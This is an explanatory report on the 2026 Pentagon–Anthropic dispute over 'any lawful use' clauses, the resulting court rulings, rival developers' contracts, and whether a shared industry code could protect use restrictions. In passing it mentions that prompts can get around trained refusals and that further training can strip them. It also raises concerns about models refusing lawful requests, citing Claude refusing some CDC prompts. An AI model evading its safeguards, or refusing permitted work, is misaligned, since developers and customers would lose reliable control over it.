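# Can shared industry standards protect AI developers from government pressure to drop use restrictions?

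## What use restrictions are and how a shared code might protect them

A use restriction is a term in a contract or published policy that forbids customers from using a product for a stated purpose. Companies that build AI models set many of these, such as bans on using a model to write malware or commit fraud. Governments are also customers, and in January 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) told its officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all contracts for AI services. The clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two restrictions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon punished the company for refusing.

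Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI are among the handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Because they compete, a government that one of them refuses can turn to another. A shared code is a set of rules that competing firms or members of a profession agree to follow. Such a code might prevent this, because if every frontier developer held the same restriction, no rival could profit from one firm's refusal. But a code also puts many firms' policies in one place, where a government could weaken them all at once. Whether to adopt one is a practical question, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body.

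### Usage policies

A developer's usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, lists the uses the developer forbids. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected 30 developers' policies from April 2024 and counted 127 distinct prohibited uses. Developers make these lists legally binding by writing them into their terms of service or, for downloadable models, into the licence. They can then limit or close the account of a customer who breaks the rules.

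The lists differed in content and length. All 30 developers banned illegal content, but only seven explicitly banned content related to weapons. Anthropic had 69 prohibited uses, OpenAI 46, and the search startup Perplexity 12. Developers also change their lists independently and whenever they choose. In January 2024, OpenAI reportedly deleted a line that had ruled out "military and warfare" uses. These counts are old now, but anyone drafting a shared code still has to decide whose list to start from.

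A published policy may not settle what a government customer can do, either. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans weapons design, targeting software and the tracking of people without their consent, including for battlefield management. But it also lets the company sign contracts with certain governments that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", if Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate. An army or intelligence agency with such a contract is subject to the restrictions in that contract. The public usually cannot read these restrictions, and a code limited to published policies would not cover them.

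### Contract, training and monitoring

A use restriction written into a contract is hard to enforce against the government. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that the government, unlike an ordinary customer, can end a contract whenever it likes and order changes to the work. Under the usual procurement rules, a contractor who objects must typically keep performing and seek money later. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals reportedly take a looser form, the "other transaction" agreement, which gives the supplier only the remedies it negotiated. The supplier may have the right to withdraw, but by the time it does, the forbidden use has already happened. When OpenAI explained its own Pentagon contract, it said that it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms. CFR's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* responded to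 that answer with open disbelief.

Developers can also train the restriction into the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely, so a developer can teach the model to refuse certain requests. Klyman calls the resulting rules for the model a model behaviour policy, as distinct from a usage policy, which governs what users do. A trained refusal works at the moment of use, without legal action, but it is imprecise. A request to sort a list of names, for example, often doesn't reveal whether the list is for a payroll or a surveillance programme. Users can also get around refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and further training can remove them.

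Monitoring software is the third place a developer can build in a use restriction. A classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers, can block a forbidden use or flag it to the developer's staff. This requires the developer to keep the model on servers where its own software runs. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes all three layers: contract language, safety-trained models, and a cloud-only deployment with classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates, watched by staff with security clearances. A developer that releases its model for download loses most of this control because it cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines.

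However, OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", and Tillipman asks which term would prevail if a classifier blocked a lawful request. A January memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggests that the government would expect the lawful request to go through. It told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman reads as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would bar AI systems from refusing to produce outputs because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Protecting only the contract wording would therefore leave restrictions exposed in supplier policies and technical guardrails.

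### Safety standards are a different thing

A safety standard is a rule on how a developer tests, secures or releases a model. It might require a developer to check before release whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, or to guard the model's files against theft. Neither rule limits what an army may do with the model. A developer could therefore meet every such standard and still sign an "any lawful use" clause.

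Klyman found that the European Union's AI Act and the voluntary commitments US developers made to the White House both call for disclosure about acceptable uses, but neither requires developers to restrict any particular use. A shared industry code could easily have the same gap.

Safety standards and use restrictions overlap in training and monitoring. A code that forbade members to deliver models with their safeguards removed would be a safety standard, but it would also preserve any use restrictions those safeguards enforce. OpenAI took roughly this position for itself when it said that it would not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models. A code that does not mention military use could protect some use restrictions this way, but only those whose violations software can detect.

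### What a government can do to a developer that refuses

The mildest response for a government that dislikes a developer's use restrictions is to buy from another seller. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that buyers have this option and that such restrictions are extremely common in technology contracts.

Blacklisting is a stronger form of pressure. On 27 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced a supply chain risk designation, which excludes a supplier from defence systems on national security grounds. Chatham House noted that the government had historically reserved such labels for Chinese and Russian companies such as Huawei. Hegseth also appeared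 to threaten to bar the Pentagon's other suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic, which would have cut the company off from the cloud and chip firms it relies on.

A government can also compel supply. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) separates the president's one uncontroversial power under that Korean War statute from the others. The uncontroversial power is the priority order, which requires a company to serve the government first when selling a product it also sells to others. Compelled contracting and allocation would let the president make a company accept work on conditions the president sets, and the government has barely used the allocation power since the 1950s. How far those powers reach depends on whether a use restriction is written into the contract or trained into the model. If the government demanded Claude without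 the contractual limits, it could argue that it wanted the same product on different terms, and Anthropic would reply that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the statute's breadth favours the government in that dispute. An order to retrain Claude looks much more like a demand for a new product, and it also raises free speech questions. A restriction trained into the model therefore has better legal protection against this statute than one written into the contract.

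The Act's future is undecided. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would limit priority powers to declared national, natural-disaster or public health emergencies. The bill cleared committee 41 to 0. Most of the existing Act's provisions were due to lapse on 30 September 2026. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* reported that Congress extended those provisions in a stopgap funding bill that runs to 11 December.

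Government control over the release or export of models affects a developer's whole business, whether or not it makes defence sales. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

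Finally, officials can threaten any of these measures without carrying them out. Breaking a formal order under the Defense Production Act is a crime, so a company has reason to settle before receiving one. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth, who threatened to invoke the Act in February, only needed the threat to be credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, and did not need to win in court.

Here, state coercion means threats or penalties that a government uses to change a firm's policy, beyond declining to buy from it. Taking the contract to a competitor is not coercion, however much money the refusing firm loses. A priority order is not coercion either, because it leaves the usage policy unchanged. Blacklisting a firm for its refusal is coercion, as is forcing it to supply its product without use restrictions. Release and export controls become coercion when officials make permission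 depend on a change of policy. An informal threat counts as coercion if carrying it out would be coercion.

Courts have not settled the legal limits on government pressure against AI developers. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Four weeks later a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

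### Pressure for more restriction and pressure for less

Most industry codes written under government pressure were responses to governments that wanted more restrictions. American film studios, comic book publishers and broadcasters adopted content rules while officials threatened censorship or tighter regulation. In AI, Chinese regulators listed 31 risks in February 2024 that developers must guard against, including subversion of state power. Klyman found that Baidu's and DeepSeek's usage policies drew directly on the official wording and closely matched each other. The Pentagon, by contrast, is asking developers to restrict less.

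A code's effect depends on whether the government wants more restriction or less. When it wants more, a code gives it part of what it wants and spares the industry a law. A firm that breaks the code may bring that law on the whole industry, so its rivals have a reason to discipline it, and the government is content to let them. When the government wants less restriction, a firm that breaks the code wins the contract. The code is then an obstacle to the government, which has strong reason to divide the member firms or capture the body that runs the code.

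Film and comics codes lasted a long time, but this is weak evidence that an AI code would survive pressure from the Pentagon. They are better evidence of the danger that officials can steer an entire industry through one committee. A few cases are more like the present one, notably the psychologists' ethics code during the military interrogations of the 2000s and the drug makers that refused to supply drugs for executions. In both, the state, or part of it, wanted help that a profession or an industry had grounds to withhold.

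### Why a substitute supplier matters

A government's threat to drop a supplier is more credible when it has a good alternative. Let *v* be the value to the government of a refusing firm's model, and *s* the value of the best model it can get without the restriction. By excluding the firm, the government loses *v* − *s*. If a rival's model is nearly as good, that loss is close to zero, and the firm should expect the government to carry out the threat. The firm then loses the business, and the use it objected to goes ahead on the rival's model.

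While the Pentagon was fighting with Anthropic, it was also negotiating with three other leading labs, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees protested in an open letter, writing that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The employees added that this tactic works only if no company knows where the others stand.

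Their remedy, openness, would be enough if each company preferred to keep its restriction as long as the others kept theirs. If some company would rather take the contract whatever its rivals do, openness fails, and only a rule with penalties could make that company keep its restriction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected at least one such company. In remarks to staff that Tillipman quotes, he said a competitor, "which I assume will be xAI", would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

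A code that bound every capable supplier would lower *s* and make excluding a supplier more damaging for the government, but it would not end the pressure. If every supplier refused, a government would have less reason to blacklist them and more reason to compel them to supply. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

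### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real companies. Four labs are under pressure to drop a restriction, and each independently has a 0.8 probability of keeping it. The chance that all four keep it is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 0.998. If one body decides for all four labs instead, and also has a 0.8 probability of keeping the restriction, then either all four keep it, with probability 0.8, or none do, with probability 0.2.

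| Arrangement | All four hold | At least one holds | None holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides independently | 0.41 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| One body decides for all | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

On average, 3.2 labs hold in each row. The code makes it about twice as likely that all four hold, and 125 times as likely that none do. It helps if the restriction is meant to deny the government a use altogether, since that requires all four to hold. But it does harm if the aim is for at least one developer to keep the restriction, so that customers can still choose that developer and someone is left to fight in court.

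If a fifth, equally capable lab stays outside the code and sells without restrictions, the government can get what it wants even when the other four all refuse. Even if the fifth lab had a one in ten chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse would be only 0.08 with the code and 0.04 without it. An equally capable outside supplier therefore removes most of the code's benefit but leaves its main danger, the 0.20 chance that all four members give way together. A weaker outsider does less damage, because the government would have to accept lower quality to switch to it.

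The example's least realistic assumption is that the labs decide independently. They faced the same department in the same weeks, and each lab's answer changed the stakes for the rest. When one lab gives in, the department has a substitute, so the next lab to refuse has more to lose. A public refusal, on the other hand, may encourage the others to hold. Suppose that half the time a common cause leads all four labs to the same answer, and half the time they decide separately. Without any code, the chance that all hold rises to 0.60 and the chance that none holds rises to 0.10. Both the benefit and the harm of a code then shrink.

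The 0.8 probability that the body holds is also an assumption. Shared legal costs and less fear of being undercut might raise it, while giving the government a single target might lower it. The body makes a united refusal more likely than four independent labs would if its probability of holding is above 0.41, but it would have to be almost certain to hold to match the probability that at least one of the four does.

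## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

### From contract to ultimatum

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 under restrictions that Anthropic wrote, and at first did not object to them. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's 59-page *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had a separate model, Claude Gov, and looser terms than the public. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

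In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From 4 December to 4 March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

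While the Pentagon and Anthropic were talking, Hegseth issued the "any lawful use" order in his AI strategy memo of 9 January, in a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". From then on, any developer with a similar restriction could expect the same demand as Anthropic.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended, and the government has not disputed her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not call Claude unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners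 and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei wrote in a public statement on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access Hegseth wanted. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### What each side was defending

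Anthropic gave different reasons for the two restrictions. On weapons, Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He presented both limits as based on knowledge of the product, not as "second-guessing" the military, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also told the court that giving up these limits would contradict its values and founding purpose.

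The Pentagon's case for "any lawful use" rests mainly on command authority. Hegseth and Trump argued that the commander-in-chief decides what the armed forces do within the law, and that a supplier that forbids lawful uses takes part of that decision for itself. Michael called this an "operational veto". The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said publicly that it had no interest in the two disputed uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the dispute was about who decides, regardless of what the department planned to do.

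Michael also feared that Claude might fail, or that Anthropic might withdraw it, in the middle of an operation. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. He also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic took no action to stop that use, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to it. Still, a commander could reasonably find a system unworkable if using it might require a phone call to the manufacturer. Thayer makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to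 a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic has a stronger case for restricting weapons uses than for restricting surveillance. Manufacturers often say that a product is unfit for some purpose, and the Pentagon can check that claim because it tests each Claude model before using it. Amodei's argument about surveillance was also partly about reliability, but mostly about the law being out of date. He may be right, but a firm that restricts a use for that reason is asking for more than the law requires, which an "any lawful use" clause is meant to prevent. Developers who put both restrictions in a shared code would have to defend the weapons restriction mainly on engineering grounds and the surveillance restriction mainly on policy grounds.

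### The ban and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

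Michael then wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed a formal determination the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." Later that week, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Hegseth used two laws. Congress wrote the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage through suppliers. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. In its brief in the case on the 2018 law, Anthropic (2026) said that it did not receive one determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

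| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation | 8 April: judges leave it in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by 2 to 1 |

The announcements hurt Anthropic's business before any court ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to express doubts about working with it, and one partner moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue and cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

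Anthropic's customers suffered too. In a brief to Lin's court, trade associations representing government contractors described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members feared that the government could do the same to them without findings or a hearing. TechNet (2026) and three other technology associations also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The associations have a commercial interest in limiting the Pentagon's power over suppliers, but their members' fear is relevant to a shared code because firms that saw how a designation hurt Anthropic's partners have a reason to avoid signing anything that might get them designated too.

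In court, government lawyers described a much narrower restriction than Hegseth's post had. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, and even to write software for its national security systems under a general licence. Hegseth did not withdraw the post.

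### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On free speech, she found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. Hegseth's announcement accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for finding a higher risk. Government lawyers replied that the department would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin did not believe them, because the restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised the company, and nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the press reported the dispute.

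She also found that the government had violated due process by barring Anthropic from federal work before showing it the evidence or letting it respond. A hearing might have mattered, because Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during combat. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not contest, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. In March, Michael dropped his claim in a second sworn declaration, a week after the first. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

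Lin's reading of the 2010 law matters most for other developers. Under that law, the danger must come from an adversary who might sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise undermine it. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. She wrote that a company does not become an adversary because it asks probing questions or "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

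The procedure was also defective. The law requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth asserted that they were not available without discussing any alternative. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to order contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

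Lin also thought the official reasons were a pretext. Hegseth called Anthropic a danger to national security days after threatening to use a law that would have treated it as essential. Afterwards, Michael kept negotiating, and White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model.

However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no final action. Her ruling protected the company from punishment for its restrictions but did not require the Pentagon to accept them. She held that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

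### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The three judges in Washington were more deferential to the government from the start. When they declined to suspend the designation in April, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

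At oral argument in May, two judges focused on the technology. Judge Gregory Katsas said "it might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, saying she saw no evidence of maliciousness and calling Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

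Katsas wrote the September decision and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the central holding that the department "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems, or in its contractors' work on them, posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. Katsas treated weighing a new technology's risks as part of the secretary's job, and found that Hegseth had violated neither the statute nor the Constitution.

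Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also faults the majority's reading. He writes that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress's own words point to different threats.

According to Eastman's (2026) summary in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, supporters of the Pentagon took the outcome to mean that it does not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. But Lin had already said that the department could stop buying Claude. The D.C. Circuit went further by approving a formal national security finding, which also keeps Claude out of the systems that other contractors supply.

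### Where the rulings conflict

The two cases concern different statutes, so both results could in principle stand. But the judges interpreted the same events differently.

The judges disagreed about what caused the designation. In their April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the D.C. Circuit judges attributed it to Anthropic's refusal. Lin attributed it to the company's public criticism. Hegseth's ultimatum is evidence against her account, because he told Anthropic directly that the designation would follow if it did not accept his terms. But he made that threat only after weeks of press coverage, and government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this argument as a concession that accepting the terms would not have prevented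 the designation. The refusal and the criticism probably both played a part.

Another disagreement is about what could go wrong with Claude, and whether Anthropic's limits were only contractual or also built into the model. Lin found that the military usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov's monitoring software scored prompts for risk, but it could not block them, and Anthropic could not read the scores. Bot Mutiny's account of the appeals court's opinion also describes the two restrictions as contractual.

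But a model's behaviour depends on its training as well as the contract. Lin noted that Claude Gov kept some of the commercial model's three protections (training, real-time safeguards and the usage policy). In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version. In May, Katsas and Rao asked about this kind of unpredictability, where a model might refuse a lawful order, or carry it out badly, without anyone at Anthropic deciding that it should.

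Lin answered that this is true of every developer's models. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box", and the department tests each new version before using it. Her argument is a persuasive reason not to single out Anthropic, but it does not show that the risk is small. If unpredictability justifies excluding a supplier, the Pentagon could use it to exclude any frontier developer.

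The safer place for a developer to put a restriction may depend on which law the government uses. Rozenshtein argued that a restriction trained into a model is better protected against the Defense Production Act than one written into a contract. Under the supply chain laws, however, the trained restriction could be the greater liability, because it gives the government more reason to fear that the model will fail during an operation. Lin's ruling depended partly on the fact that Anthropic had stated its limits openly and could not enforce them from inside the model.

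### Where the appeals stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court could rehear the case and still uphold the decision.

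In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the separate August judgment as well.

If both main rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but it cannot stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Civilian agencies could decide for themselves whether to buy Claude.

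### If every developer had the same terms

A shared code would have taken away Hegseth's best bargaining point. He told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, which implied that Anthropic was both unusual and replaceable. Lin recorded this remark among the undisputed facts. Hegseth could not have made it if OpenAI, Google and xAI had all held the same two restrictions. Trump would also have found it harder to dismiss the restrictions as the ideology of one "radical left, woke company". Whether a code would have removed the legal ground for punishing one firm depends on which court is right.

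On Lin's reasoning, a shared code would help a good deal. An openly stated contract term is not sabotage, however many suppliers insist on it, so every signatory would have the same defence under the 2010 law. A code would also provide better evidence of retaliation if the government singled out one firm. If four developers had identical restrictions and the Pentagon designated only the one whose chief executive had criticised it in the press, the government could hardly blame the restrictions. Anthropic had no such comparison, so it had to prove the motive from officials' posts and the timing of events.

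However, the speech part of Lin's ruling protects a firm's public argument for its restrictions, not the restrictions themselves. A developer that signed a code but said nothing publicly would have little basis for a retaliation claim, though it could still rely on the statute's definition and on due process. The Pentagon could also lawfully decline to buy from any signatory.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning suggests that shared standards would not protect developers. Katsas asked whether the department had enough support for treating Claude as a risk, and a supplier does not become less risky because its rivals have the same terms. Another firm with the same restrictions and equally unpredictable models could face the same finding. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing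 Pentagon demands. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). While the decision stands, a code would expose every signatory to exclusion, and the department could use the membership list to identify firms to consider.

If the Pentagon excluded every signatory at once, it would lose most of the best models. Excluding one would do it little harm if the remaining signatories offered equally good models on the same restricted terms. The Pentagon would gain no new uses by dropping that firm, but it would frighten the others. Lin thought this was the purpose in Anthropic's case, and described the measures as a public example, presumably aimed at other AI companies and defence contractors. A code that only aligned its members' terms would not prevent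 this tactic. To stop it, the members would have to promise to act together when the government punished one of them, which raises much harder antitrust questions than agreeing on a text.

A united industry might do better or worse than Anthropic in emergency hearings. In April, the D.C. Circuit judges gave Anthropic's losses limited weight because they fell on "a single private company". Excluding several developers would do more commercial harm, but it would also deprive the armed forces of more technology. Judges who were reluctant to interfere in the military's dealings with one supplier during a war might be even more reluctant to do so with four.

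The other danger is that the government could force developers to drop their restrictions. Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it, and Lin used that contradiction against him. If every leading developer refused, he could avoid the contradiction by calling all of them essential and relying only on the Defense Production Act. The developers would then be fighting over a statute that neither court has applied to use restrictions, and Lin's rulings on sabotage would do little to help them.

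A carefully drafted code could address some of the Pentagon's practical complaints. It could define exceptions in advance, so that no commander would have to call a company during an operation. It could also bar members from changing or disabling a deployed model, and give the department time to test each new version. Anthropic already worked under these last two conditions, but Michael misunderstood the one about changing or disabling models when he wrote his memo, and a published rule would have been harder to miss. Such a code would not satisfy an official who objects to any private limit on lawful military action, but it would make it harder to present that objection as a fear of sabotage.

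## How rival AI companies responded to the Pentagon's terms

OpenAI and Google both said they shared Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, then signed contracts allowing any lawful use. No shared industry code bound them to those limits. Their decisions between February and May 2026 are a rough test of what happens when leading developers state similar limits in public but negotiate separately.

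### From one classified supplier to eight

When the dispute began, Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Axios reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok ran on unclassified systems, where the companies had already lifted their ordinary safeguards. The Pentagon wanted all three on classified networks under an "all lawful use" standard. One official admitted that the clash with Anthropic also helped the department show the other three companies what to expect.

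xAI agreed first, telling the Pentagon that it accepted the standard at any classification level. It had a deal by 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum.

On the evening of 26 February, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the dispute was "an issue for the whole industry". He said OpenAI had long believed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and that humans should stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions. But he also wanted a classified contract covering every use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. The two companies described their limits in the same words but were already asking for different contracts, because Anthropic wanted to exclude some lawful uses.

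OpenAI reached its agreement late the next day, hours after Anthropic's deadline. Altman said the Pentagon agreed with his principles and "reflects them in law and policy". Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* cites a source who said the restrictions followed existing law and Pentagon policy and were not meant to create new legal standards.

Some customers boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, resigned. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic" (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language on surveillance.

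Google signed on 27 April. Its contract allows "any lawful governmental purpose", according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put the technology of seven companies on classified networks, and added Oracle a few hours later. The first seven were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which by then included xAI) and Reflection, a startup that had not yet publicly released a model. In its press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Pentagon said the agreements allow "lawful operational use" and that having many suppliers would prevent "AI vendor lock".

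Microsoft showed that a company could support Anthropic in court without joining its refusal. On 10 March, Microsoft (2026) filed a brief backing Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order. Seven weeks later, it was one of the eight companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Officials hoped the new agreements would also push Anthropic to drop its objections, according to a New York Times report that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited in a July letter to Hegseth. Warren asked for the full contracts. She also asked whether all eight were identical and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies that signed them narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. She wrote that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

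### What OpenAI's contract forbids

OpenAI has published only part of its contract. The published clauses allow "all lawful purposes" and then add limits, so the question is whether those limits forbid anything the law allows.

On surveillance, the first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities, but did not mention public information. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to promise not to collect Americans' public information in bulk, including location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. The Pentagon refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*. Government agencies can lawfully buy such data, so Amodei thought existing law was not enough.

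The 2 March amendment came much closer to what Anthropic had wanted. It says the Pentagon "shall not" intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI added that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its services without a new agreement. Of the limits the eight companies have published, this one most plausibly goes beyond existing law.

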